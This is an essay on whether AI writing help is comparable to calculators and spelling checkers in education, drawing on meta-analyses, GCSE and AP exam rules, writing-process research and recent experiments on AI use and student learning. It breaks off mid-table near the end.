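Voinea and colleagues also count a third meta-analysis, by Li and Ma (2010), as calculator evidence. It combined 46 studies with almost 37,000 learners and found an average effect of +0.28. But Li and Ma studied computer technology in general, so their figure has little to do with pocket calculators. Hodgen and colleagues think an average over such different technologies is hard to interpret as anything more than a general effect of novelty. In Li and Ma's own data, programmes that ran for more than a year had smaller effects than those that lasted a term, as one would expect if novelty explains part of the gain.

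The evidence on calculators has limits too. Most of Ellington's studies tested pupils straight after the lessons, and too few tested them again later for her to draw conclusions about what they retained. The pupils also used calculators in lessons where a teacher was still teaching arithmetic, so we can learn little from them about children who do all their homework on a calculator. Much student use of AI looks more like that kind of homework than like supervised classwork.

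Voinea and colleagues report that the largest gains came from lessons that teachers designed around the calculator, with smaller gains from lessons that used it only for drills or checking answers. They add that good teaching mattered more than having a device in determining who benefited.

### Younger and weaker pupils

Hembree and Dessart found one exception, Grade 4, when pupils are nine or ten. In seven studies of that grade, pupils who used calculators did worse on tests without them by 0.15 standard deviations, or about a mark and a half on a test with a standard deviation of 10. Hembree thought sustained calculator use at that age appeared to damage basic skills. The children adding up restaurant bills in Santa Ana were also in Grade 4.

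With only seven studies, and each grade checked separately, a bad result could arise by chance. But other evidence points the same way. Hodgen's earlier analysis of international test results from 2007 found that Year 5 pupils, the same age as American fourth-graders, did worse in countries that placed no limits on calculators than in countries that restricted or banned them. Year 9 pupils did better in the unrestricted countries than in those with a ban. Countries differ in many other ways, so calculators may not be the cause. A five-year study of English primary schools found lower attainment among children who could use calculators on most days, and also among those who could hardly ever use them.

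In a 2008 experiment, Bethany Rittle-Johnson of Vanderbilt University and her student Alexander Kmicikewycz studied how calculators affected elementary school children who were learning multiplication. *Use of Calculators* (Cavanagh, 2008) reports that using a calculator made no difference to the later performance of children who already knew their multiplication well, but worsened it for those who struggled. Rittle-Johnson said that children who knew few multiplication facts did better on later tests if they had worked out the answers themselves (Vanderbilt University, 2008).

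On this account, a child's age matters because it roughly indicates what the child already knows, so low attainers of any age should also be at some risk. Hembree and Dessart found a negative effect for low attainers (−0.11), but it was small enough to be due to chance.

However, children can start using calculators young without harm. In the Calculator-Aware Number project in England, children used calculators throughout primary school. Their teachers also taught them to calculate in their heads by breaking numbers into parts, and expected them to decide when a calculator was worth using. In a follow-up study, these children understood arithmetic better, were more fluent, and used calculators less often than children from other schools. Hodgen and colleagues take this as evidence that children can learn to regulate their use of a tool if someone teaches them how.

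### Why the test conditions mattered

In both meta-analyses, the calculator groups did much better when the test allowed calculators than when it did not. *The Impact of Electronic Calculators on Educational Performance*, an earlier review of 34 studies, found a similar pattern for computation but hardly any benefit for pupils' understanding of concepts.

The gap is large because the two kinds of test measure different skills. Suppose a class spends a term using calculators to work out percentages, and is then asked for 17.5% of £86.40. A pupil with a calculator only needs to know what to type to get £15.12, while a pupil without one also has to do the multiplication. The term's work should help a lot on a test that allows calculators, but it gives pupils no practice at multiplying by hand.

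This leaves room for disagreement about which test is right. The mathematician Lynn Arthur Steen told the Los Angeles Times that adults estimate and use calculators, and that hardly anybody uses paper and pencil for anything. On that view, a test with a calculator is the realistic one. Saxon would have said that such a test hides whether the child has any number sense.

Schools can also mislead themselves by using only one kind of test. If pupils learn with calculators but are tested without them, the school will see little gain and may decide that calculators are useless. If pupils also have calculators in the test, the school will see a clear gain but won't know what they can do without one.

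### How mathematics exams settled it

Examiners settled the question of calculators by testing students both with and without them. In England, most pupils take exams called GCSEs at about sixteen, and a government regulator, Ofqual, sets the rules for the exam boards that write them. Its *GCSE Subject Level Conditions and Requirements for Mathematics* (2017) requires boards to reserve between 33% and 50% of the marks for questions that students must answer without a calculator.

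AQA, one of the largest boards, stays close to the lower limit. Its *Specification at a glance* lists three papers of 80 marks each for the current GCSE. Students may use a calculator in Papers 2 and 3 but not in Paper 1, so a third of the marks come from unaided work. Any topic in the course can come up in any paper, so students must be ready to tackle every topic without a calculator.

By contrast, students do most of the American exam in AP Calculus AB, a university-level course taken in high school, without a calculator. The multiple-choice section in May 2026 had 30 questions without a calculator and 15 that required a graphing calculator, according to the College Board's *AP Calculus AB Exam*. Students then had six longer problems, four of them without a calculator. If all the multiple-choice questions count equally, two thirds of the score comes from work done without a calculator.

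A likely reason for the higher share of unaided work is that a graphing calculator can do more of a calculus course than an ordinary calculator can do of GCSE mathematics. It can plot a function, find where it crosses zero and estimate the area under it. If so, the more of a subject a tool can do, the more of the exam students must do without it. Two exams from different countries for students of different ages can't establish that as a rule, but it would be a sensible one.

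Some parts of the AP Calculus exam require a calculator. The College Board tests whether students can use one well as a separate skill from working without one. According to its *AP Exams Calculator Policy*, students can now use a graphing calculator built into the exam software. For calculus, it appears only in the parts that require it, so nobody has to collect calculators halfway through.

Ofqual's underlying concern was validity, meaning whether a mark is good evidence of what it is supposed to show. In *Decisions on regulating use of calculators in new GCSEs*, it chose to focus more on whether exam boards produce assessments that are fit for purpose than on how they produce them.

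Ofqual has treated formula sheets in the same way. Its *Proposed changes to the assessment of mathematics, physics and combined science GCSEs* (2026) confirms that students will keep getting sheets of formulas and equations in these exams for as long as the current courses last. Ofqual did this because the Department for Education had changed its expectations about the content of the subjects. Once a course no longer expects students to memorise a formula, providing it does not supply knowledge the exam is meant to test.

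When a tool supplies a skill, schools can therefore either test the skill without the tool, as with arithmetic in Paper 1, or decide that students no longer need it, as with remembering formulas. In the 1980s reformers wanted schools to do a lot of the second. David Pagni, an education professor in California, thought schools could spend some of the weeks they gave to long division on logic, reasoning or statistics instead.

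Exams split into calculator and non-calculator papers rely on supervision. An invigilator can see a calculator on a desk, but exam boards don't know who used one for homework. This is tolerable because students who have relied on a calculator all year will find out in the non-calculator paper if they can't work without one.

### Spelling checkers in exams

Spelling checkers never caused a dispute on this scale, but English exam boards are stricter about them than about calculators. Students who type their answers must normally switch off spelling and grammar checks and predictive text. The Education Endowment Foundation's *What maths teachers need to know about pupils using calculators* notes that pupils use dictionaries but do not take them into spelling tests. The same reasoning explains the exam boards' rule, because even a history exam in England gives a few marks for spelling, punctuation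 and grammar.

Some students have a disability or learning difficulty that makes writing very hard, and a board may let them dictate to a scribe. But dictating a word doesn't show that a student can spell it. Cambridge OCR, another of the boards, applies the same reasoning to software. It treats a word processor as a scribe if the spelling checker, grammar checker or predictive text is switched on. The student then can't earn the marks for spelling but can earn some of those for punctuation and grammar. With all these features off, the student can earn every mark.

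Cambridge OCR also requires a cover sheet with the script, listing which features of the word processor the student used or, with a human scribe, what the student dictated. Students who use a scribe or speech recognition can earn some or all of the language marks if there is evidence that the work is theirs.

JCQ, the exam boards' joint body, applies a similar principle to other kinds of help. Under its *Access Arrangements and Reasonable Adjustments* (2025), for the 2025–26 school year, a school that wants a practical assistant for a disabled student must first consult the subject teachers to make sure that the assistant's tasks would not invalidate what the exam is meant to assess. The boards have a legal duty to make reasonable adjustments, and they try to remove obstacles without doing for students what the exam is testing.

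Using a spelling checker can affect very few marks. Each of AQA's two GCSE history papers carries 84 marks, 80 for history and 4 for spelling, punctuation and grammar. Suppose that Tom, the bad speller with the essay on the slave trade, has a disability that entitles him to type one of these papers with the checker on. He would keep all his history marks and get nothing for spelling, but might still earn something for punctuation and grammar. Even if he lost all four language marks, that would be less than 5% of the paper. The examiner could still trust his history marks, because the checker didn't help him explain why Parliament acted when it did.

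In GCSE English Language, accuracy matters much more. Each of AQA's two papers carries 80 marks, half of them for a piece of the student's own writing. Examiners award 24 of those 40 marks for content and organisation and 16, or 20% of the paper, for technical accuracy, which covers spelling, punctuation, and the range of sentences and vocabulary. The same software correcting the same kind of mistake would therefore interfere with a much larger part of what this exam is meant to test.

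### A dispute over Grammarly

Outside exams there is no cover sheet, and the student and the teacher may disagree about what kind of help the student had. In autumn 2023 Marley Stevens, a student at the University of North Georgia, handed in a paper for a criminal justice course. By her account, she had used the free version of Grammarly only to fix spelling and punctuation. Turnitin, the software that many universities use to check for copied or machine-written text, flagged the paper as AI-generated. Her instructor gave it zero and the university put her on academic probation. She said she lost a scholarship because the zero lowered her average. She made her case on TikTok, where it drew wide attention, and pointed out that the university's website had recommended Grammarly to students.

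Stevens's account may be incomplete, and the finished paper could not show whether she or a program had written its sentences. The timing made matters worse, because Grammarly had gone from correcting text to generating it only that spring, a few months before she wrote the paper. A university could reasonably recommend the old product on its website while an instructor reasonably tried to keep out the new one.

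Cambridge OCR avoids this problem by asking which features the student used rather than which software. If Stevens had used the software only to correct her spelling and punctuation, she would have been in much the same position as Tom in his history exam. An instructor marking a criminal justice paper could have taken off a few marks for accuracy, or none, and trusted the rest. If an AI assistant had written the analysis, hardly any of the marks would have shown much about the student's own work. But an instructor who asked which features a student had used on a paper written at home would still have to take the student's word for it.

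### What the marks are for

Calculators and spelling checkers are narrow tools, but they have caused real trouble whenever they supplied the skill that somebody was trying to teach or test. Calculators did so for nine-year-olds who were still learning to multiply, and spelling checkers do so in English exams. The argument against comparing AI with calculators relies mostly on the kind of tool, so it should also consider which skill is being taught or tested.

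This partly supports the defenders of AI, because it means that no tool is safe or dangerous in itself. A student who asks an LLM to order the reference list for her physics report has not handed over any work that the report is meant to assess. Schools also sometimes decide that a skill is no longer worth testing, so defenders can reasonably ask whether some of what essays test is still worth testing.

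Calculators and spelling checkers are a weaker precedent for allowing LLMs once we count the marks affected. On Tom's history paper, a spelling checker can affect at most 4 of the 84 marks, whereas an LLM could write every answer and put all 84 in doubt. In mathematics, banning calculators from Paper 1 protects 80 of the 240 marks. Examiners can safely allow them in Papers 2 and 3 because students still have to read the question and decide what to work out. An LLM can do that too, so allowing one in those papers would undermine the other 160 marks. To protect the marks as well as the calculator rules do, examiners would have to ban LLMs from all three papers.

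## Is writing the sentences part of the thinking?

Calculators could take over arithmetic because it can easily be separated from the rest of a problem. Suppose a student wants to know how long it will take to repay £600 at £35 a month. She writes 35*n* = 600, rearranges it to *n* = 600 ÷ 35 and divides on a calculator, which shows 17.14. She decides that this means eighteen months. Dividing by hand would not have improved her algebra.

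Defenders of the calculator comparison could say that writing the sentences of an essay is a routine step, like the arithmetic in a math problem. Suppose Leila does the work she skipped last time. She goes through her notes on abolition, chooses a thesis, picks her evidence and puts her points in order. Then she asks an AI to turn the list into paragraphs. If composing only puts finished thoughts on paper, she has done everything her teacher wanted. But if she would have worked out some of the argument while composing, she has handed part of the thinking to the AI without noticing.

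### Bergstrom and West's case

The biologist Carl Bergstrom and the information scientist Jevin West teach an online course about AI, and students ask them why they allow calculators but not ChatGPT. Bergstrom and West answer in *The Human Art of Writing* that arithmetic is mechanical and has a single right answer, while there is no single right way to say something in writing, and one reason to write is "to figure out what we think". Someone who leaves the writing to an AI therefore loses a chance to think.

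The lack of a single right answer doesn't prove much, since there are also many good ways to lay out a bibliography. Their complaint that LLMs write mediocre prose, like the complaint about errors, weakens as the models improve, but their claim that people work out their views by writing does not.

Bergstrom and West accept an LLM as a proofreader, as they would accept a friend. They object to having one turn a bullet-point outline into an essay, which is what Leila did. However, their reason is that the model may have copied its wording, and this objection doesn't apply if the wording is original. Showing that Leila has lost some of the thinking requires evidence about what happens when people compose.

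### Planning, translating and reviewing

*Writing as Sampling* (awellis, 2025) distinguishes two readings of "writing is thinking." On the weak reading, writing supports thinking because it puts ideas where the writer can inspect them and frees working memory, the small amount a person can hold in mind at once. If so, another aid might work as well, perhaps even an AI draft. On the strong reading, some of the thinking happens in the act of writing, and writers arrive at thoughts they could not have had without it.

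Much of the research goes back to Linda Flower and John Hayes's *A Cognitive Process Theory of Writing* (1981). They recorded people composing aloud, including their false starts and abandoned sentences, because writers who describe the process afterwards tend to tidy it up. They described three processes: planning what to say, translating ideas into words, and reviewing the result. Thomson stresses in *the process of writing* (2026) that any of these can interrupt any other, even mid-sentence, though people often imagine them as stages. Hayes and Flower had already noted in *Writing as Problem Solving* (1980) that writing can change the writer's goals.

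A paragraph on abolition shows how this works. Leila's plan has two lines, "petitions led to abolition" and "biggest campaign 1792", and she starts with her claim:

*Parliament abolished the slave trade in 1807 because so many people had petitioned against it.*

She adds her evidence:

*The largest campaign came in 1792, when Parliament received about 500 petitions.*

Reading the sentences together, she notices a gap of fifteen years. If the petitions were the cause, why did Parliament wait so long? She tries "although Parliament was slow to respond", but that only restates the problem. She goes back to her notes and finds that the House of Lords stalled the 1792 proposal, and that in 1806 abolitionists won a ban on supplying slaves to foreign colonies by presenting it as a measure against France. She deletes both sentences and writes:

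*Petitioning had made abolition a popular cause by 1792, but it became law only after its supporters had won a partial ban as a measure of war.*

This is a different and better thesis. The problem was already in the plan, but she didn't see it until she wrote "because" and had to say how the two lines were connected. An AI working from the same list might have written "after years of sustained petitioning" and hidden the gap. A good model might also have pointed out the gap, but then she would not have found it herself.

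The theory also explains why few teachers mind spelling checkers. Thomson describes writers who get stuck trying to perfect each sentence, focusing on spelling and syntax instead of what they want to argue. A spelling checker leaves them more attention for the argument.

### Telling what one knows and changing it

Plenty of writing involves no discovery of this kind. The psychologists Carl Bereiter and Marlene Scardamalia distinguished two ways of composing. In one, *knowledge telling*, the writer takes a cue from the topic, searches memory for something relevant, checks that it fits, writes it down, and uses it as the cue for the next idea. The result can be sensible even though the writer never worked on the argument.

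In *knowledge transforming*, the writer moves back and forth between deciding what to believe and deciding how to argue for it. For example, a writer might look for an example to strengthen an argument, find that it doesn't fit the belief, change the belief, and then have to change the argument. Leila's paragraph developed in roughly this way.

In *Cognitive Operations in Constructing Main Points in Written Composition*, Bereiter, Burtis and Scardamalia (1988) asked 36 schoolchildren and six adults to think aloud as they planned a one-page essay on whether children should choose their school subjects. The researchers rated each main point. "No, I don't think students should choose" got the lowest rating, and "The degree of choice should increase with age" got the highest. People with the lowest-rated points typically reached them in about 15 seconds, while the others typically took over six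 minutes. Only four people, all adults, reached the highest rating. On average they used nearly five of six kinds of planning move, such as checking whether their ideas fitted together, while the lowest group used almost none.

A second experiment showed that writing every word of an essay doesn't guarantee that the writer has thought about its main point. Pupils in Grades 5 and 11 wrote about an occupation that people don't appreciate enough. Eight pupils from each grade later ranked three statements of their own essay's main point, one of which gave a side issue instead. The Grade 11 pupils' rankings broadly matched the researchers' (an average correlation of 0.56), but the average correlation for Grade 5 was zero. These figures are rough because so few pupils did the ranking, but the younger pupils' other answers also suggested that they had never had a main point in mind.

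A student who only writes down what she already knows does little thinking as she writes, so an AI that writes the sentences for her takes little thinking away. But this won't reassure a teacher who wants her to learn to work out her ideas by writing.

### Finding the point while drafting

Galbraith and Baaijen (2018), in *The Work of Writing*, argue that deliberate problem solving is only part of how writers discover things. In their view, much of what people know about a topic is implicit, and they find out what they think by producing connected sentences, each prompted by the one before. Writers could perhaps do the deliberate problem solving in a careful outline, but if a machine then wrote the prose, they would miss what they might have discovered by writing it themselves.

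One of their participants was writing about whether dependence on computers and the internet was good. She had set out the good and bad effects but had no conclusion. She wrote that people can enjoy something in moderation, remembered a slogan from alcohol advertising, and tried the idea on health insurance forms and online games. She eventually reached "enjoy the internet but in moderation". She made that her title, deleted the paragraphs that had led her to it and wrote a short new conclusion. A teacher reading the essay would see no sign of how she got there.

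The evidence that this is common is weaker than the example. In a 1992 experiment by Galbraith, people who tend to adjust what they say to their audience had more new ideas when making notes, while people who go by their own feelings had more when writing full text. So whether writing full text matters may depend on the writer.

In *Discovery Through Writing*, Baaijen and Galbraith recorded writers' keystrokes and linked gains in understanding to both spontaneous sentence production and large-scale revision. One of these habits went with better text and the other with worse, so a good essay doesn't reliably show that its writer discovered anything. They also note that researchers had usually assumed a link between writing and understanding without testing it directly.

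### Does writing about a subject help people learn it?

The classroom evidence is stronger, though it concerns a broader question. *The effects of writing on learning in science, social studies, and mathematics* (Graham, Kiuhara and MacKay, 2020) combined 56 experiments with pupils in Grades 1 to 12 and found that writing about the material improved learning by an average of 0.30 standard deviations. It left out studies in which the writing and comparison groups had different amounts of teaching time or covered different content, so the gain isn't simply the result of extra lessons.

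Clearing House Unterricht's *Learning through writing* (2023), a review from the Technical University of Munich, reports that the experiments involved 6,235 students and that the plausible range for the average effect was 0.20 to 0.41. About 61% of the students who wrote did better than the average student in the comparison groups. Its companion table, *Individual findings of the meta-analysis at a glance* (2023), puts the effect at 0.42 for argumentative writing, but this is based on only seven studies, and Graham and colleagues found no reliable difference between kinds of writing.

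Most of the experiments compared students who wrote about the material with students who didn't, but 27% compared more writing with less. In one of these, 73 tenth-grade biology students studied biotechnology for six weeks, and all wrote a textbook article for younger students. Half then wrote a newspaper article that developed their ideas, while the others copied from the board or filled in worksheets. The groups did equally well on a test after the first article. The students who wrote the second article scored 0.70 standard deviations higher on a test after it, and 1.09 higher eight weeks later.

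The experiments show that students learn more when they write about a subject than when they write less about it or not at all. But the students also chose what to say and how to organise it, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of composing the sentences. Brief notes counted as writing, so Leila may already have gained something from making her plan. Only 15% of the studies were in social studies, the subject closest to her history essay.

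Nor is writing the only way to learn to think. In *Writing and Learning in View of the Lab*, Prendergast watched undergraduates working with scientists and found that lab work mainly developed other abilities, such as manual dexterity and a trained eye, and that this work also encouraged higher-order thinking.

### Dictation, translators and editors

Defenders of AI drafting point out that writers have always had help with their words. Inframethodology's *Why Scholars and Students Should Write Their Own Sentences and Paragraphs* (2026) reports that Daniel Kodsi, editor of the Philosophers' Magazine, compares AI drafting to using a dictionary, an editor or a style guide, though the piece itself takes the opposite view. Webb-Davies's *The Toxic Simplicity of "Writing is Thinking"* adds translators and speech-to-text software to the comparison, and argues that the ideas remain the writer's own.

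Writing aids differ in what they leave to the writer. Hayes's revised model of writing separates four processes: proposing ideas, putting them into words, transcribing the words and evaluating the result.

| Kind of help | Ideas | Wording | Spelling and typing | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling checker | Writer | Writer | Writer and tool | Writer |
| Dictation to a typist | Writer | Writer | Typist | Writer |
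| Translation of a finished text | Writer | Writer, then translator | Both | Both |
| AI prose from the writer's plan | Writer | AI | AI | Writer, if she checks |
| AI essay from the question alone | AI | AI | AI | Perhaps nobody |

Dictation is a poor precedent for AI drafting because the person dictating still forms every sentence and can hear and revise it. O'Sullivan makes this point in *Writing is thinking* about Milton, who dictated *Paradise Lost*, and Henry James, who dictated his late novels. James's style changed when he began dictating, which O'Sullivan takes as a sign that the way people compose affects what they think.

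He is less convincing when he says that thinking is never complete before the words are found. In Bereiter and colleagues' experiment, 34 of the 42 people wrote an essay whose main point was at the same level as the one in their plan. The researchers had pressed everyone to plan thoroughly, so people may do this less often on their own. But the participants planned aloud, so they had found words for their ideas without writing the essay's sentences. Someone who has argued a case aloud several times may likewise discover little new by writing it down.

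Webb-Davies has a different objection, based on her own experience. She has difficulties with working memory and with organising tasks, and writing nearly ended her academic career. She says many parts of the writing process block thinking for a lot of people. This fits the theory well, since spelling, wording and argument all draw on the same limited attention. A school that makes students with these difficulties type every sentence may see less of their thinking.

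### When drafts become cheap

In *Writing Is Not Thinking*, the economist Johan Fourie (2026) accepts that composing can form ideas, but denies that people must do every part of it themselves. He divides scholarly writing into seven tasks, including transcription, making a vague idea explicit enough to inspect, producing alternatives, and deciding which claims the evidence supports. He argues that AI has made text much easier to produce but has done much less to make it easier to judge.

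He treats an argument as a search among possible versions. If an author has *B* hours, and each version takes *c*ᵥ hours to produce and *c*ₛ hours to check against the evidence, she can examine

*n* = *B* ÷ (*c*ᵥ + *c*ₛ)

versions. Suppose she has 40 hours, and each version takes seven hours to write and one to check. She can examine five. If AI cuts the writing to one hour, she can examine twenty. Even if the writing took no time at all, she could examine only forty, because checking still takes an hour each.

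Suppose an author chooses among AI-written versions of a passage, and their quality is spread evenly between 0 and 100. If she always recognises the best one, her choice will score about 83 on average with five versions and about 95 with twenty. If she can't tell a good version from a bad one, she will average 50 however many she has. On this account, authors who write none of the words may still contribute a great deal, because the whole gain from having more versions depends on how well they choose.

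Fourie's model assumes that easier drafting doesn't affect the quality of the drafts or the author's ability to judge them. The economist Deirdre McCloskey, whom he discusses at length, argues that content and expression can't be separated, because authors find the details and flaws of an argument by writing it out. Fourie concedes that his calculation works best when the two hardly interact, as in describing a settled method. It works worst for an original argument from uncertain evidence, and an essay on why Britain abolished the slave trade is much closer to that. He adds in his supplement that easier drafting won't necessarily improve the argument if writing the versions changes them.

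Choosing also becomes harder for someone who has seen a draft first. Fourie cites an old study in which engineers copied features of an example design, including flaws the researchers had warned them about. He also describes a recent experiment with 2,582 people, some of whom wrote about a public question with an AI that suggested text favouring one side. Those people ended up about 0.4 points closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than people who wrote alone. Reading the same arguments as fixed text had less effect. The researchers thought the act of writing in support of the position had changed people's minds, even though the AI supplied some of the words.

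### Does practice build judgement?

Fourie's answer to the worry about learning is that judgement is a skill that people build up by using it and lose by neglecting it:

next year's judgement = (1 − *δ*) × this year's judgement + what practice adds

Here *δ* is the share that fades each year. Practice means putting ideas into words oneself, revising, checking claims against sources, and getting feedback. An editor who wants one good article may care little about the author's judgement next year, but a university teaching first-year students should care a lot.

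His evidence for this is indirect. A meta-analysis of 86 studies found that people remember material better when they produce it themselves than when they read it, by about 0.40 standard deviations. Most of the studies tested memory for simple verbal material, though, and the advantage shrank as the material became more complex. The meta-analysis by Graham and colleagues, by contrast, tested knowledge of school subjects. In an experiment with almost a thousand secondary-school mathematics students, those who had practiced with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot later scored 17% below students who had never had it. Students who used a version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the loss.

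None of this research measured whether people got better at judging arguments. Fourie also admits that his list of what counts as practice is a modelling choice. Practice may work differently for beginners, who often learn more from studying worked examples than from struggling alone. Students at Middlebury College who had AI wrote less, read more and learned more, so composing is not the only practice that helps people learn.

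The claim that people need practice to judge well is therefore plausible, but the evidence that they must practise by writing finished prose is much weaker. Fourie's own model separates practice in judgement from writing prose. Asking an AI to improve the language of an account one has already worked out may do little harm to one's judgement, whereas asking it for the account itself takes away the practice of forming one. He recommends that authors write down their question, claim, evidence and doubts, however roughly, before they ask for prose. Leila did some of this, but her note that petitions led to abolition didn't explain how, which was the hardest part. If she had written even one clumsy paragraph explaining it, she would probably have noticed the fifteen-year gap.

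Fourie used several AI models to help draft and revise his own article, and says so on its first page. He had years of research to draw on when deciding what to keep, so we can learn little from his example about a student who is still learning to make those decisions. He suggests giving some authors an AI draft at the start and giving others AI help only after they have made their own attempt, then testing both groups later on new problems without AI. If the first group did just as well and stayed no closer to the draft's framing, he would accept that starting from an AI draft does authors little harm.

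## What do students learn when AI does part of the writing?

Fourie's proposed experiment ends with new problems that authors must solve without AI, because the articles they wrote with it would not show what they had learned. Students' essays have the same limitation. Suppose Leila would get 58 for an essay she wrote alone and gets 70 with AI. The extra twelve marks could come from sentences the AI wrote, from things she learned while working with it, or from both, and her teacher can't tell which from the essay. If she writes about another historical cause a week later without AI, the AI's sentences can no longer raise her mark, but anything she learned still can.

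Psychologists distinguish performance, which is how well people do during practice, from learning, which is change that lasts after a delay and in new conditions. Aysa Fan (2026) stresses in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* that the two can move in opposite directions. They did so in the experiment with secondary-school mathematics students. During practice, students with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better than students without one, and those whose chatbot gave hints did 127% better. In the later exam without AI, however, the ordinary-chatbot group did worse than the group that had practised without a chatbot, and the hint group only matched it.

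Something similar may be happening outside experiments. Fan cites an analysis of 3.2 million interactions on an online learning platform. After ChatGPT came out, students spent less time on the kinds of problem it could answer. Their scores rose on unsupervised tests but fell on supervised ones, so a school that looked only at unsupervised work would have seen an improvement. Students weren't randomly assigned to use AI, and other changes may have played a part.

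### An essay in thirty-five minutes

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports the kind of test Leila's teacher would need, run with 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont. Each student got one of three technical topics at random: blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing. Most knew little about any of these. They had up to 35 minutes to learn about their topic and write an essay of about 500 words. One essay question was which of three barriers to carbon capture mattered most, similar to the weighing of causes Leila's teacher wants.

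All the students could read an introductory text and search the web. In half of the computer labs, they could also use AI, with a ChatGPT account already open on their screens. Supervisors watched every lab. Everyone then answered five questions on the topic without help. About a week later, the students came back, not knowing they would be tested again. They answered ten questions and spent 20 minutes writing a second essay on the same topic, again without AI or notes.

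| What the researchers measured | Average without AI | Gain for students allowed AI | Gain in standard deviations | How often chance alone would give a gap this big |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided test at once | 56.3% | +7.2 points | 0.28 | 2.1% |
| Unaided test a week later | 50.0% | +3.9 points | 0.21 | 6.8% |
| First essay, AI allowed | 5.50 out of 10 | +0.45 | 0.34 | 2.4% |
| Second essay, unaided | 4.47 out of 10 | +0.33 | 0.24 | 8.3% |

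The students who could use AI did better on all four measures. Neither result from the second week met the usual research standard, which is a gap that chance would produce less than 5% of the time. Still, the results from two different kinds of test were in the same direction. In the second essays, markers saw the clearest improvement in how students used evidence and examples (0.35 standard deviations).

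The averages also include the roughly 30% of students in the AI labs who never used the ChatGPT account. Contractor and Reyes estimate larger gains for students who used AI because they were allowed to, about 0.41 standard deviations immediately and 0.30 a week later.

About one in ten students in the AI labs afterwards admitted to using forbidden help during the immediate test, compared with one in a hundred in the other labs. Excluding the students who admitted it reduces the immediate gain from 0.28 to 0.15. On the later test, in the second week, nobody admitted to cheating and the supervisors caught nobody. The later gains are therefore better evidence of learning, even though they are smaller and less certain.

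Students did not accurately judge how much they had learned. Those who had AI rated their knowledge no higher than the others did, although they scored higher. Students who had worked without AI guessed that it would have raised their scores on the second test by an average of 25.5 percentage points, more than six times the gain that Contractor and Reyes measured. Students who had been in the AI labs guessed 3.0 points, which was close to the measured gain.

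Both groups worked for about 33 of the 35 minutes. Students without AI spent 53% of that time on writing, including notes and planning. Students with AI spent about five percentage points less on writing and about four points more on reading and searching. They also enjoyed the task more.

Contractor and Reyes explain the pattern with a model in which a student cares about both knowing the topic and handing in a good essay. If she uses AI as a tutor, she learns more from each minute of reading, so she has more reason to read. If she has AI write the essay, her own effort no longer improves what she hands in, so she has less reason to read or write and learns less. On average, Middlebury students must have gained more from tutoring than they lost by having AI write for them.

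These results may not apply to ordinary homework. The students were in a supervised room with little else to do, so they had no reason to finish early. In a dormitory, a student can use AI to turn three hours of work into one and spend the other two on something else. Contractor and Reyes say their results don't show that AI will raise learning overall.

### Asking for an explanation or for the essay

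People can use AI for *augmentation*, where it helps them do the work, for example by explaining a concept, or for *automation*, where it does the work for them. If the argument against the calculator comparison is right, students who automate their essays should learn less than students who use AI to help them write.

To test this, Contractor and Reyes had a research assistant read the ChatGPT conversations and sort the students by how they had used it. Of the 107 students in the AI labs, 75 used the account. The research assistant classed 61% of these 75 as augmentation users, 9% as automation users, and 27% as mixed users, who did both. The remaining 3% had only off-topic conversations. The table shows the difference, in standard deviations, between each group and all the students who worked without AI.

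| | Augmentation (46 students) | Mixed (20 students) | Automation (7 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of first essay that software classed as AI-written | 21% | 57% | 86% |
| First essay, AI allowed | +0.09 | +0.89 | +1.50 |
| Unaided test at once | +0.34 | +0.58 | +0.29 |
| Second essay, unaided | +0.23 | +0.25 | −0.14 |
| Unaided test a week later | +0.24 | +0.28 | −0.24 |

The results match what the argument predicts. The automation users handed in by far the best first essays, but their advantage had disappeared a week later. The augmentation users' first essays were hardly better than those of the students without AI, but they did somewhat better than those students on both tests.

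But 9% of 75 people is only seven, and their result on the later test is so uncertain that the true difference could plausibly be anything from a loss of one standard deviation to a gain of half of one. When Contractor and Reyes had an AI model sort the same conversations, it put 18 students in the automation group instead of seven.

The students also chose how to use the AI, which makes the comparison hard to interpret. A student who has ChatGPT write her essay on CRISPR may have little interest in the subject, and she would then have learned less than her classmates with or without AI. The automation users spent about 15% less time on the whole task than the augmentation users. To measure the effect of delegating, we would have to compare the automation users with students in the other labs who would have delegated if they could. Nobody can identify those students, so Contractor and Reyes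 had to use everyone who worked without AI as the comparison group.

Self-selection could also have worked in the other direction, with some of the seven automation users delegating because they already knew the subject. They got 43% on the test before the session, compared with 31% for students in the labs without AI. But that 43% is 15 right answers out of 35, so the difference may be due to chance.

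Software classed more than half of the text in the mixed users' first essays as AI-written, yet a week later they did as well as the students who had mostly asked for explanations. There were only 20 mixed users, so this could easily be luck. If it isn't, students who have AI write some of their sentences may lose little, provided they also use it to understand the subject.

### Answers, hints and people who ignored the AI

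The much larger trials that Fan's paper cites, with 1,222 participants, also compared people who asked AI for answers with people who asked for hints. They tested people on fractions and reading passages instead of essays, so they can't show what happens to writers, but they do show how quickly AI help can affect what people do without it.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, 2026) recruited American adults online. In the first trial, some of them worked through 12 fraction problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had already given GPT-5 each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and get the answer. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave participants three more problems. Those who had just lost the AI solved 57% of these, compared with 74% for those who had never had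 it.

Part of that gap came from how the researchers chose whose results to count. They dropped anyone who could not solve at least three of the first 12 problems, but people with AI could pass this check by asking for the answers, so weak participants stayed in the AI group and were dropped from the other. In the second trial, the researchers checked everyone's skill before the AI appeared, and the gap shrank to 71% for the AI group against 77% for the other, or 0.20 standard deviations. In the third, which used reading passages from practice tests for the SAT, an American college admissions test, it was 76% against 89%, or 0.42.

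Fan's paper reports a loss of 0.42 across all the trials, but that figure fits only the reading trial, which was the smallest. The second trial is the largest and avoids the flaw in the first, so a modest loss is the safer conclusion for fractions.

Participants who had lost access to the AI also skipped more problems, although in the second trial the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Liu and colleagues think people get used to quick answers and then find ordinary effort harder to bear. The sessions lasted about 15 minutes and the researchers tested people immediately, so the trials don't show whether the effect lasts until the next day. Participants also earned the same money whether or not they learned anything. Ellington's meta-analysis found almost no loss of this kind with calculators, but the pupils in the studies she analyzed also had a teacher.

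After the second trial, Liu and colleagues asked the people with AI how they had used it. The answers look like strong support for the distinction between augmentation and automation:

| How people used the AI | Share of people with AI | Problems solved after the AI was gone |
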